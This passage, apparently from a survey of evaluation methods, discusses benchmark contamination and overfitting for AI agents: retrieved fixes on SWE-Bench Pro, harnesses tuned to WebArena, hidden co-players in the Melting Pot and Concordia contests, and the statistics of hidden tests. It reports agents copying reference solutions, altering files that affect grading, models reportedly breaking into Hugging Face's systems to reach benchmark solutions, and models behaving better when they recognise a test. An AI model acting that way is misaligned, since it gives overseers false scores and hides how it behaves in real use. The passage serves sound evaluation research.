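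Bug-repair tests are more exposed, because the original developers' fix is usually on a public web page. Jain measured this at Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro without knowing which had passed. The model had found the fix on the web in 57% of the attempts and in the repository's history in 9%. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

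Jain then removed the history and blocked almost all internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point. Cursor uses its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in showing that public ones are unreliable, but it also reported that Composer 2.5 had the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro.

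The share of passes that relied on retrieved fixes overstates how much those fixes inflated the score. Such passes made up about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points, yet removing the sources lowered its score by only 14 points, so the model could evidently repair most of those bugs without help. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that one leading model copied the reference solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and still solved 237 of them when the site was blocked. Even the 14-point drop may include some loss of legitimate help, because blocking the internet also cuts the agent off from documentation that a working programmer would consult.

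An environment can also contain the answer from the start, if the test's builder restores a project's files to an earlier state but leaves the later version history in place. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes this fault in the official SWE-bench environments and notes that training in the same environments can teach a model to look for later changes. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the same fault in that benchmark's original setup. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

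Agents do not always exploit such a leak. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four of the agentic benchmarks it used were vulnerable, through either the repository history or web search. With the history removed, an automated judge and human reviewers looked for copying in the models' runs and found no significant amount.

Dan and colleagues closed both routes when they revised SWE-Bench Pro. They removed later changes from the history and allowed the agent's environment to connect only to the model. They also began grading each repair in a fresh copy of the environment, because some agents had altered supporting files that affected the grade but were not part of the submitted repair. They repaired or retired 480 of the 731 public tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 that remained. Faulty tests had lowered scores on the old version by rejecting sound repairs,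 while leaks had raised them by letting agents pass without making one. The tasks and their original fixes are still public, so models can still be trained on them despite the new restrictions.

Angulo and colleagues count answers acquired during a test as a type of contamination, which they say differs from the other types because it belongs to a particular run. The makers of a benchmark cannot certify that it is free of this problem, since that depends on what each evaluator lets the agent reach and on what the agent then does. Whoever reports the score has to say what access the agent had and check the trajectories. Keeping answers unpublished does not necessarily put them out of an agent's reach. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were seeking a benchmark's solutions, according to OpenAI's first account, or its scoring system, according to an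 independent investigation.

### Harnesses tuned to the published tasks

A developer can also overfit the harness to the published environments. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop and a forum modelled on Reddit. STeP, then the top agent on WebArena's public leaderboard, contained instructions written for the benchmark's particular tasks. For example, it reached a user's forum profile by adding a fixed ending to the site's address. This worked every time on WebArena but would fail on a site with differently structured addresses, and its success is little evidence that the agent can find its way around an unfamiliar page.

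Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark makers are responsible for preventing such shortcuts, because designing one test well is easier than inspecting every agent. What the makers should hold back depends on how general an ability they claim to measure. The last column of the table applies the scheme's four levels to an imaginary web agent.

| Claim about the agent | What to hold out | Example |
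|---|---|---|
| It handles one known kind of case | New cases of the same kind | Different orders from the same shop |
| It performs one task even when conditions change | Cases under changed conditions | Orders after the shop has redesigned its pages |
| It handles many tasks in one domain | Tasks it has not met | A refund, when the developer has practised only orders |
| It works in any domain | Domains it has not met | Repairing a program |

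A hidden test at the wrong level can miss the fault. If WebArena had included secret tasks on the same forum, STeP's fixed address would have worked on those too. To support a claim about general ability on the web, WebArena would have needed hidden tasks of new kinds, preferably on sites with a different layout. As with Whiteson and colleagues' target distribution, a broader target requires more to change between practice and test. Even then, the developer learns a little from each score the evaluator returns.

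One way to measure this kind of tuning is to change familiar tasks slightly. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and adjusts the reference solutions and tests to match. In a replication for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper presents these drops as signs of tuning to particular benchmarks. However, the two models' scores fell by similar amounts, as they also would if the alterations had simply made the tasks harder.

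### Safety tests that models recognise

Many safety tests measure what an agent would do, whereas capability tests measure what it can do. An evaluator might give an agent access to a company's email, including messages that reveal a plan to replace it, and see whether it tries to interfere. If the model treats the scenario as a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real work. Publication makes the test easier to recognise, because the scenario and discussions of its purpose can end up in training data. Publication can therefore distort the result even though the scenario, unlike a bug-fixing task, has no answer to copy.

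*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The study collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. The score was the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test item as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against a human baseline of 0.92. The models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. The results show that models can tell tests from real use when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted.

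In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) examined whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. They report causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions, such as withholding information they should have disclosed, when their reasoning treated the situation as a test of alignment than when it did not. An agent's rate of misconduct in a recognisable test can therefore be lower than its rate in use.

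A model cannot remember a scenario that is new and has been kept secret, but it can still notice that the scenario is artificial, for instance because the company has only five emails in its system and all of them bear on the dilemma. Such a scenario may be as recognisable as a published one, and its secrecy may give the evaluator unwarranted confidence in the result. Small technical details can also reveal a test. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a program called jq. The evaluator had installed a later version in which the bug no longer occurred, so the agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and began to search for the fix. Fresh scenarios help only if they also resemble the situations in which people will use the agent, down to details such as software versions, irrelevant files and plausible dates.

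### Open channels and unexplained gaps

It is much easier to show that a score could be contaminated than to show that it is. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) covers nine configurations on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking for coding, web browsing, science and customer service. For each configuration, the paper examines whether test material could have entered the training data, whether the agent could have retrieved it during the test, and whether the harness had leaked it. It classifies each of these three channels as closed only if there is complete evidence that nothing could pass through it.

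None of the 27 channels met that standard. Retrieval was open in seven configurations and partly open in the other two. Training exposure was partly open in all nine, because the auditors could not establish which models' training data was recent enough to include the material. They confirmed leaks in the harness in four configurations, where material such as reference answers had entered the agents' prompts or examples, or the evaluator's inputs. One of these leaks had since been repaired. The auditors confirmed no cases of retrieval and could not establish that any score was inflated.

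They also re-examined a finding from *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, an earlier study by Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, that models were much better at identifying the files to repair in SWE-bench Verified than in projects outside it. Yang and colleagues instead paired each benchmark issue with another bug fix of similar date and size from the same project. They removed every pair in which either report revealed a file's name, which left 100 pairs. GPT-4.1, allowed three guesses per issue, scored 71% on the benchmark issues and 61% on the others. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for this 10-point difference ran from −3 to +23, so it could be due to chance. The comparison issues were public and may also have been in the training data, in which case the difference would understate the effect of exposure.

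Even a reliable gap between results on SWE-bench Verified and on newer or private tasks would have more than one explanation, because the newer or private tasks may just be harder. Engineers selected the issues in SWE-bench Verified for being clearly written, and a clear report makes it easier to find the faulty file. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says the benchmark mainly tests simple bugs in a small set of well-known projects.

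Suppose an agent repairs 90% of easy bugs and 40% of hard ones, and has never seen any of them. If 80% of the public tasks are easy, it scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80% on them. If only half of the private tasks are easy, it scores 65% on those. The 15-point gap comes entirely from the mix of tasks. Differences in grading can also produce a gap. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, names three conditions for treating a pass as evidence of ability: the test matches the work the agent is meant for, the solution does not come from exposure, and the grader rejects wrong answers. The public and private parts of a benchmark can differ in any of these respects.

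Comparing several models helps, because a harder set of tasks should also lower the scores of models that never saw the public set. Another approach is to keep the same tasks but disguise them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, kept the bugs in SWE-bench Verified the same but reworded the bug reports, replaced file and function names with invented ones, reordered the code, and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Four models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points. In the three models tested on each change separately, the new names lowered scores the most. In one Django task, the agent still produced the same repair but took 217 actions instead of 37.

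Losing the familiar names could make any repository harder to work with, even one the model had never seen. Chen and colleagues therefore applied the same disguise to 110 issues that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, and they concluded that the disguise removes familiarity and does not make the tasks harder. But the same model had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and a proportional loss here would be only four or five issues, a difference small enough to be masked by chance. The disguise also does not distinguish memory of the test from knowledge of the project. An agent that has read a lot of Django code will lose time when the names change, but someone who wants it to maintain a Django site would count that knowledge as part of its ability.

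## Hidden co-players: the Melting Pot and Concordia contests

An evaluator can publish the test environment but hide the co-players. Developers can then practise for as long as they like, but they have to prepare their agents for unfamiliar partners. Researchers tried this in two public contests, Melting Pot in 2023 and Concordia in 2024. Concordia used a text-based simulator.

### Ten rounds with an unknown partner

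The prisoner's dilemma shows how much can depend on the co-player. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a test consists of ten rounds with the same partner, and the developer knows all these rules.

If the developer also knows that the partner always cooperates, the agent should defect every time and earn 10 × 5 = 50 points. Cooperating would earn only 30. Now suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, which means that it cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. The policy that earned 50 points now earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14 in all. Cooperating throughout still earns 30. (Defecting in the last round only would earn 32.)

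A developer who does not know which partner to expect has to guess. If a share p of the partners always cooperate and the rest play tit-for-tat, always defecting earns an average of 50p + 14(1 − p) = 14 + 36p points. Defecting is better than cooperating if p is above 4/9, or about 44%.

The developer could instead build an agent that tests its partner. It defects in the first round, cooperates in the second, and checks whether the partner punished the defection. If so, it cooperates from then on; otherwise, it keeps defecting. The table adds a third, "grim" partner that cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects forever.

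| Agent's policy | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner is grim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 14 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Probe, then decide | 48 | 29 | 5 |

The probing agent does well against the first two partners and very badly against the third. Melting Pot's version of the game has grim partners and partners that forgive one defection but not a second. Against a partner that forgives one defection, the probing agent would earn 20 points. Anyone who knows the rules can work out these scores, but choosing the best agent requires knowing the partner. When the co-players are hidden, the developer must either guess which partner the agent will face or build an agent that copes with all of them.

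### A public world with hidden inhabitants

Melting Pot applies this idea to small two-dimensional worlds that agents see as coloured pixels. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 such worlds, called substrates. A substrate includes the layout, the objects and the rules. Developers may train a group of agents in it without limit. The evaluator then places some of these focal agents among bots from a background population they have never met. Each combination of a substrate and a background population is a scenario, and the suite has more than 250.

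The contests include unfamiliar co-players because agents that train together can overfit to each other. For example, a group might learn to take turns at a task, then fail when a newcomer does not know whose turn it is.

Melting Pot tests for this in two modes. In resident mode, the focal agents are in the majority, and the scenario usually tests whether their way of cooperating holds up when a few unfamiliar players are present. In visitor mode, they are in the minority and often have to notice and follow the majority's conventions. For example, in the seven-player game Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, but cleaning takes time away from eating. A resident scenario might place five focal agents with two bots that never clean, while a visitor scenario might place one focal agent with six bots that take turns cleaning.

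The main score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average reward of the focal agents:

score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m,

where m is the number of focal agents and each R is one agent's expected reward. If two focal agents earn 10 and 20 while five bots earn nothing, the score is 15. It would still be 15 if the bots had earned 100 each. Agapiou and colleagues considered using the total for all players, but in a zero-sum game that total is always zero. They suggested the bots' average reward as a secondary measure, because harm to the bots might indicate how the agents would affect people.

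The evaluator has to build the bots, and *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes how. A designer first decides how a bot should behave and then trains it with rewards for the corresponding events. Simple scripts combine several trained behaviours so that a bot can, for instance, clean the river only while others are cleaning it. The designers then run 10 to 30 episodes to check that the bot behaves as intended. The hidden population therefore contains only the kinds of co-player that its designers thought of.

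Anyone can install Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, including its scenarios, from its package page. The page calls the scenarios "held-out", meaning that agents should not train on them, but Agapiou and colleagues rely on researchers not to cheat. A contest with prize money needed scenarios that entrants could not download.

### The 2023 contest, phase by phase

The organisers, from Google DeepMind, MIT and the Cooperative AI Foundation among others, chose four substrates: Clean Up, a prisoner's dilemma for eight players who move around an arena, a berry-growing game for 16, and a territory game for nine. They wrote 51 new scenarios for these substrates. Each team submitted a population of agents for every substrate. The organisers scaled the scores so that 0 was the worst published baseline and 1 was the best.

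| Phase | Scenarios | What teams could learn | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | Code, details of the bots, and scores | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 hidden | Scores only | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 hidden | Nothing until the end | 80 | 23 | 8 |

This is close to the secret procedure that Whiteson and colleagues proposed in 2011, with the 22 public scenarios used for tuning. The practice phase departs from that procedure because, for ten days, teams could submit two entries a day, see their scores on hidden scenarios, and change their agents accordingly. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, told teams that the practice scenarios came from the same distribution as the final test and would therefore be a useful guide to it.

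The organisers drew the practice scenarios, three per substrate, from the same 51 scenarios that counted in the final. Teams could therefore get feedback on 12 of the final scenarios, or 24%, in advance, and a team that used every submission could have received 20 scores on them. Teams never saw the bots' code or behaviour in these scenarios, so they could not train against them directly. They could still keep whichever changes raised the score and use the results to choose their three entries for the final.

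Trivedi and colleagues report the final as a single result over all 51 scenarios, so it is unclear how much this feedback helped. Comparing each team's scores on the 12 practice scenarios with its scores on the other 39 would give some indication. The organisers could also have avoided the problem by leaving the 12 out of the final ranking.

### How the leading agents won

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote separate rules for each substrate and refined them by watching how they performed, without training any agents. Trivedi and colleagues attribute this approach's success partly to the games' fairly intuitive rules, and think learned agents might have done better in more complicated games.

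The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the rules that the winner, Marlshmallows, used for the territory game. Players in this game claim walls by firing a beam at them, and can also attack each other. Every Marlshmallows agent began with the same fixed sequence of turns and beam shots, so a neighbour that did not perform it had to be a bot. When two players met later, the agents fired the beam again as a signal. They also treated any player that had fired it more than eight times as a bot, because a focal agent had only eight other players to greet. They then tried to get the bots within range of their weapons.

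Another of the top six teams, rookie, also wanted its agents to recognise each other. In the berry game, it planned for them to turn blue, an unpopular colour. The plan failed because the team's display had swapped red and blue, an error the team noticed only on the last day.

These recognition tricks relied on two facts that the organisers had published: the evaluator fills several places with agents from the same team, and only those agents' rewards count. The tricks would fail in a scenario with a single focal agent, which would have no teammate to signal to. In the other scenarios, a team could treat every stranger as an opponent without knowing anything about how the hidden bots behaved.

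Teams with high focal scores often left the bots badly off. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only bot and then divided the territory between themselves. In Clean Up, some focal agents lined up to recognise each other, prompted the bots to start cleaning, and then left to eat apples. The problem was worse among agents with hand-written rules than among trained ones. The organisers had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and had not accounted for hand-written ones. They wanted to reward agents that achieve their goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", but the score did not measure the bots' welfare.

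The top two teams' results were also uneven, excellent in a few substrates and very bad in others. When the organisers estimated the abilities of eight entries, the one with the best overall score came out worst at the prisoner's dilemma. The final score was an average over the four substrates, so a large lead in one could make up for failure in another. Trivedi and colleagues think ranking teams by their results in each substrate would have prevented this.

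They describe both patterns as overfitting, and suspect that the hidden scenarios were more similar to the public ones than they had intended. Some similarity was deliberate, because they had built both sets from the same classes of scenario, varying details such as the mode, the number of bots, and whether the bots returned favours or followed a convention. For example, one public Clean Up scenario has a single visiting bot that is slow to trust others, and another has two. A rule that handles both would probably handle a third scenario of that type.

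The evidence for overfitting is the agents' behaviour and their uneven results, rather than a drop between public and hidden scenarios. In each phase, eight teams beat the best baseline. The agents had specialised in the four substrates and the scoring formula, which were public and did not change in the final. Testing with hidden co-players cannot detect this specialisation. The organisers would have needed a fifth, unseen substrate or a score that counted the bots' rewards.

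### Concordia: negotiating in words

Many of the same organisers ran the next contest, which used language instead of pixels. In Concordia, each agent reads a description of its situation and states in ordinary sentences what it wants to do. A game master based on a language model then decides what happens, somewhat as in a tabletop role-playing game.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five substrates. Merchants haggle over fruit, friends try to agree on a pub, workers decide whether to strike, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

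All the agents ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. Entrants supplied only the code around it (the harness), which could give an agent a memory, do calculations or break a decision into steps. The rules limited how often an agent could call the model. These restrictions kept richer teams from buying an advantage, and they mean that differences in score reflect the harness. The scores are weak evidence of what stronger models could do. Smith and colleagues add that the model sometimes failed to produce relevant output, which makes it harder to tell poor cooperation from a weak model.

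During development, teams could submit one agent every 24 hours and receive a score on public scenarios. The contest's 197 participants made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation, which used 14 hidden scenarios based on the same five situations. The organisers changed the time, place, number of players and co-players, so they hid more of the world than they had in Melting Pot.

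The organisers rescaled each score so that 0 was the lowest theoretically possible result in that scenario and 1 was the highest. The mean was 0.426, but results varied widely, and the average in one scenario was close to 0.9. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it would require. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where the labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

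The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* reports that fifteen submissions did better than the highest baseline. Smith and colleagues compared the entries with this baseline, a preset "rational agent", using a statistical model that accounted for scenario difficulty, and found that only five were clearly better. Both counts can be correct, because an agent can rank above the baseline by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

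Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher during development than in the final. Smith and colleagues say this may indicate overfitting to the development scenarios. These reports are weaker evidence than a measured gap would be, since Smith and colleagues do not say how many participants reported a drop or how large it was.

Other explanations are also possible. Some of the final scenarios contained co-players who were not inclined to cooperate, but the organisers had designed the development populations to favour cooperation. Participants also complained in a survey after the contest that a change to the evaluation model partway through had disrupted their baselines. The organisers could have separated these causes by rerunning the final agents on the development scenarios with the same model and settings.

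### Cross-play

Hidden bots take work to build, and they can reflect their designers' habits. Cross-play avoids this by having the entries play each other. After the hidden scenarios, the Concordia organisers decided the winner with a cross-play tournament between the five leading submissions and the baseline. None of the teams could have practised with the others' finished agents, but many guessed at rivals' methods from the names on the leaderboard, and a few gave their own agents obscure names to prevent this.

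The two stages ranked the agents differently. The table gives their Elo ratings. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, an agent gains points by outperforming others, with more points for outperforming highly rated agents.

| Agent | Elo on hidden scenarios | Place among 26 | Elo in cross-play | Place among 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1 | 1433 | 6 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 | 2 | 1538 | 2 |
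| super_agent | 1566 | 3 | 1476 | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 4 | 1561 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 5 | 1533 | 3 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 16 | 1459 | 5 |

The agent that led on the hidden scenarios came last in cross-play, below the baseline. It chose among several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents. This strategy may have worked better against the organisers' characters than against other teams' agents, but nobody has tested that explanation.

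The reversal involved a small rating gap. The eventual winner placed fourth on the hidden scenarios, 24 points behind the leader, and on the usual Elo scale the leader would be expected to beat it only about 53% of the time. The order also depends on how the organisers combine the results. Under four other methods, the eventual winner's place on the hidden scenarios ranged from second to thirteenth. In cross-play, three voting methods all agreed with Elo on the top three, and they put megamind fourth and the baseline last.

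Two Concordia entries also tried to recognise teammates. Sherlock looked for likely colluders and changed its strategy if it found them, while Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them. The approach was less successful than in Melting Pot: they finished 23rd and 20th respectively by Elo on the hidden scenarios.

The drawback of cross-play is that an agent's score depends on who else entered. Suppose an agent that always defects enters a ten-round prisoner's dilemma contest in which every other agent always cooperates. It averages 50 points. If it enters unchanged the next year and every other agent plays tit-for-tat, it averages 14. Relative ratings such as Elo do not solve the problem, because they could stay the same even if every agent improved by the same amount between two contests. Even within the Concordia contest, megamind's 1588 and 1433 are not comparable,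 because it earned them against different opponents.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a later contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, that tried to provide a fixed point of comparison. In it, 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four games, including a three-player repeated prisoner's dilemma. The rules were public and the co-players were mostly other entries. After an open practice stage, the organisers froze the submissions, reset the ratings and ran a final stage. They then published a fixed pool of leading agents that made few errors, and a schedule of games for testing new agents against it. The pool comes from the division for small open models, so researchers can keep running the same opponents even if companies withdraw their own models.

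The fixed opponents make results comparable across years, but developers can also train against them.

In the final stage of MindGames, other entrants' mistakes could also distort an agent's rating. In Secret Mafia, a game of bluffing and voting, 50.3% of the games contained at least one error, such as an invalid move. The organisers concluded that an agent's rank in this game could reflect how well it survived its opponents' errors as much as its strategy. The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors, but its scoring rewarded rank instead of points: the highest scorer, or everyone tied for the highest score, received +1, and the others received −1. In the two-player example, an agent that defects throughout and beats tit-for-tat by 14 points to 9 would receive +1. Two agents that cooperate and earn 30 points each would also receive +1, so the rule does not reward the extra points from cooperation.

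### What became of the hidden scenarios

The Melting Pot organisers published the contest's scenarios and bots on 27 June 2024, about seven months after the final, and added the results in a later release. According to the release notes, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, one of the contest's Clean Up scenarios used the wrong bot, and one of its territory scenarios was an exact duplicate of another. The organisers corrected the first and deleted the duplicate in a version that Ecosyste.ms dates to 19 December 2024. The final had therefore used 50 different scenarios instead of 51, and had counted one of them twice.

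AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* also required prize winners to publish, under an open licence, the code that trained and ran their agents. Anyone can therefore rerun the Marlshmallows agents and read the rules they used to identify bots.

The Concordia organisers have published their scenarios and evaluation scripts in version 1.8.9 of the software and supplied the submitted agents' code. The Cooperative AI Foundation announced version 2.0 in August 2025, so anyone reproducing the contest should use version 1.8.9 with the same Gemma model.

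Researchers can still use the scenarios from both contests as public tests to check the published results, compare a new agent with the old entries, or study why an agent failed. But the scenarios can no longer serve as hidden tests, and, as with the Animal-AI Olympics, comparisons with the original entrants may be unfair because newer agents could have trained on them. For Melting Pot, this largely depends on what the developers choose to train on. Concordia's scenarios are text in a public code repository, so a language model could have been trained on them without its developer intending it.

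A new contest would need new co-players and probably new settings. The Melting Pot organisers announced the Concordia contest as the successor to their own, but neither suite seems to have had another contest with newly written hidden scenarios since. MindGames continued work on social reasoning in games, but relied on a changing field of entrants.

### Openness in recent studies of agent teams

Two studies from late 2026 took a more open approach. One of them, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicts with cost. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs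 built by teams than for those built by a single agent.

The researchers have published magelab, the harness that runs the teams, and the code for their experiments and analysis, so outsiders can change the number of agents, their roles or who may talk to whom, and test whether the gap remains.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a limited resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. They compared these teams with a single agent that served everyone. In the budget environment, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the single agent achieved 64%.

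The researchers promise to release three of their four environments, containing 74 of the 77 scenarios, as a planned benchmark called MAMUBench. They give an address for the files but warn that the files may not be public yet. The other three scenarios, in which agents compete to get code changes into a software release, are not included.

Neither study hides co-players from the agents' developers. Srinivasan and colleagues build each team from copies of one model. This suits their question of whether a model that behaves well alone still does so in a group, but it does not test how the model interacts with unfamiliar agents, which Melting Pot's visitor scenarios do test.

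Once such environments are public, developers can tune agents to them, as happened with WebArena. *Worse Together* suggests how much this could raise scores. In the paper's clinic test, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook anyone they displaced. Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent three extra instructions: to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information that arrived through another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. The success rate of the Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with no change to the model. The researchers tested these instructions as a remedy and reported them openly, but a developer who had read the published scenarios could add similar instructions and raise a benchmark score by as much.

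## How much a hidden test can tell, and how use wears it out

Hidden environments are expensive to make, so organisers usually have few of them and use them more than once. The number of environments limits how precisely a test can measure an agent. Developers can learn a little about the hidden material from each score the organisers report.

### Environments matter more than episodes

An agent's average score is uncertain for two reasons. Some environments suit the agent better than others, and its results in any one environment vary from episode to episode. If the evaluator draws m environments at random from a larger population and runs r episodes in each, the variance of the average is

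σ²(env)/m + σ²(episode)/(mr),

where σ(env) is the standard deviation of the agent's true average from one environment to another, and σ(episode) is the standard deviation of its results within one environment. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error. The agent's average over the full population will usually lie within two standard errors of its score.

Suppose σ(env) is 0.3 and σ(episode) is 0.5, on a scale like Melting Pot's, where scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The first and last rows of the table match the practice phase and the final of the 2023 contest.

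| Environments | Episodes in each | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 0.092 |
| 12 | 80 | 960 | 0.088 |
| 48 | 20 | 960 | 0.046 |
| 51 | 80 | 4,080 | 0.043 |

With 12 environments, running four times as many episodes barely reduces the error, and even an unlimited number would leave an error of 0.087. Spreading the same 960 episodes over 48 environments nearly halves the error. Hidden environments are scarcer than episodes because somebody has to write each one, while more episodes only take more computer time.

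The precision of real tests can depend even more on the number of tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. That share is 26% in the example above. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, they found it was between 30% and 77%, depending on the model and difficulty level. They calculate that if tasks contribute five times as much variance as repeated runs, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

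Repeated runs of a task add very little information when an agent is consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 desktop computer tasks five times, and its score was identical in all five runs on 48 of them. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, one model's score on a single office task ranged from 0 to 0.68 over three runs from the same starting state. Repetition is worthwhile for an agent that varies this much, and it is the only way to get more data once the evaluator has used every available task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends several runs per task on SWE-bench Verified, which has a fixed set of 500 tasks.

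A common mistake is to treat every episode as independent evidence. For 12 environments with 80 episodes each, this would give a standard error of 0.019 instead of 0.088. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those usually reported. Even Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula for confidence intervals that divides by the total number of runs, as if the runs were independent. Environments can also resemble each other. The 51 Melting Pot scenarios shared four substrates, so a standard error of 0.043 would probably understate the uncertainty about an agent's performance in new substrates.

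Comparing two agents takes fewer environments if both face the same ones, because a hard environment lowers both scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends reporting the standard error of the paired difference. If two agents' true average scores have a correlation of 0.8 across 12 environments, with 80 episodes in each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, compared with 0.12 if each agent had faced its own 12 environments. So a small hidden test can be better at ranking agents than at measuring how good they are.

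### Luck among 10,000 entries

When there are many entries, the best score is partly luck. Suppose entrants submit 10,000 independent agents, each able to solve 20% of all possible tasks, and the hidden test has 100 tasks. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. The best of 10,000 scores is typically nearly four standard deviations above the average, so the winner scores about 35% by chance alone. On 100 new tasks, the same agent would score 20% on average. If the hidden test had 1,000 tasks, the winner would score only about 25%.

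The first ARC-AGI benchmark had a similar number of hidden tasks and returned a similar number of scores. It consists of puzzles in which the solver must work out how one coloured grid turns into another. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the benchmark's 100 private tasks had not changed since 2019 and that four competitions had returned on the order of 10,000 scores on them. They call this "a significant risk of overfitting". The score count is rough, since the 2024 contest alone received 17,789 entries, though some may not have produced a score.

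This kind of luck cannot explain why the best result on those tasks rose from 20% in 2020 to 55.5% in 2024, but it could have added several points or decided the order of close entries.

The real entries were also far from independent, because teams revised their own programs and built on each other's methods. This weakens the effect of luck. In the extreme case, 10,000 copies of an agent that always behaves the same way would all get the same score, so luck would inflate the top score no more than it would inflate a single agent's score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) studied 66 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors had been independent. The researchers calculated that,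 because of this similarity, about four times as many models could share the test set before a misleading score became likely.

The ARC entries seem to have been less alike. The 2020 entries all used some form of brute-force search, and none solved more than 20% of the private tasks, but between them they solved 49%.

### Learning from the scores

The 10,000 entrants in the example ignored their scores, but an entrant who uses each score to choose the next submission can gain much more. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated reporting on one hidden set as "a slow information leak".

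Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. On a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, it could work like this:

1. Submit 100 answer sheets filled in at random.
2. Keep the sheets that score at least 50%.
3. Answer each question the way most of the kept sheets answered it.

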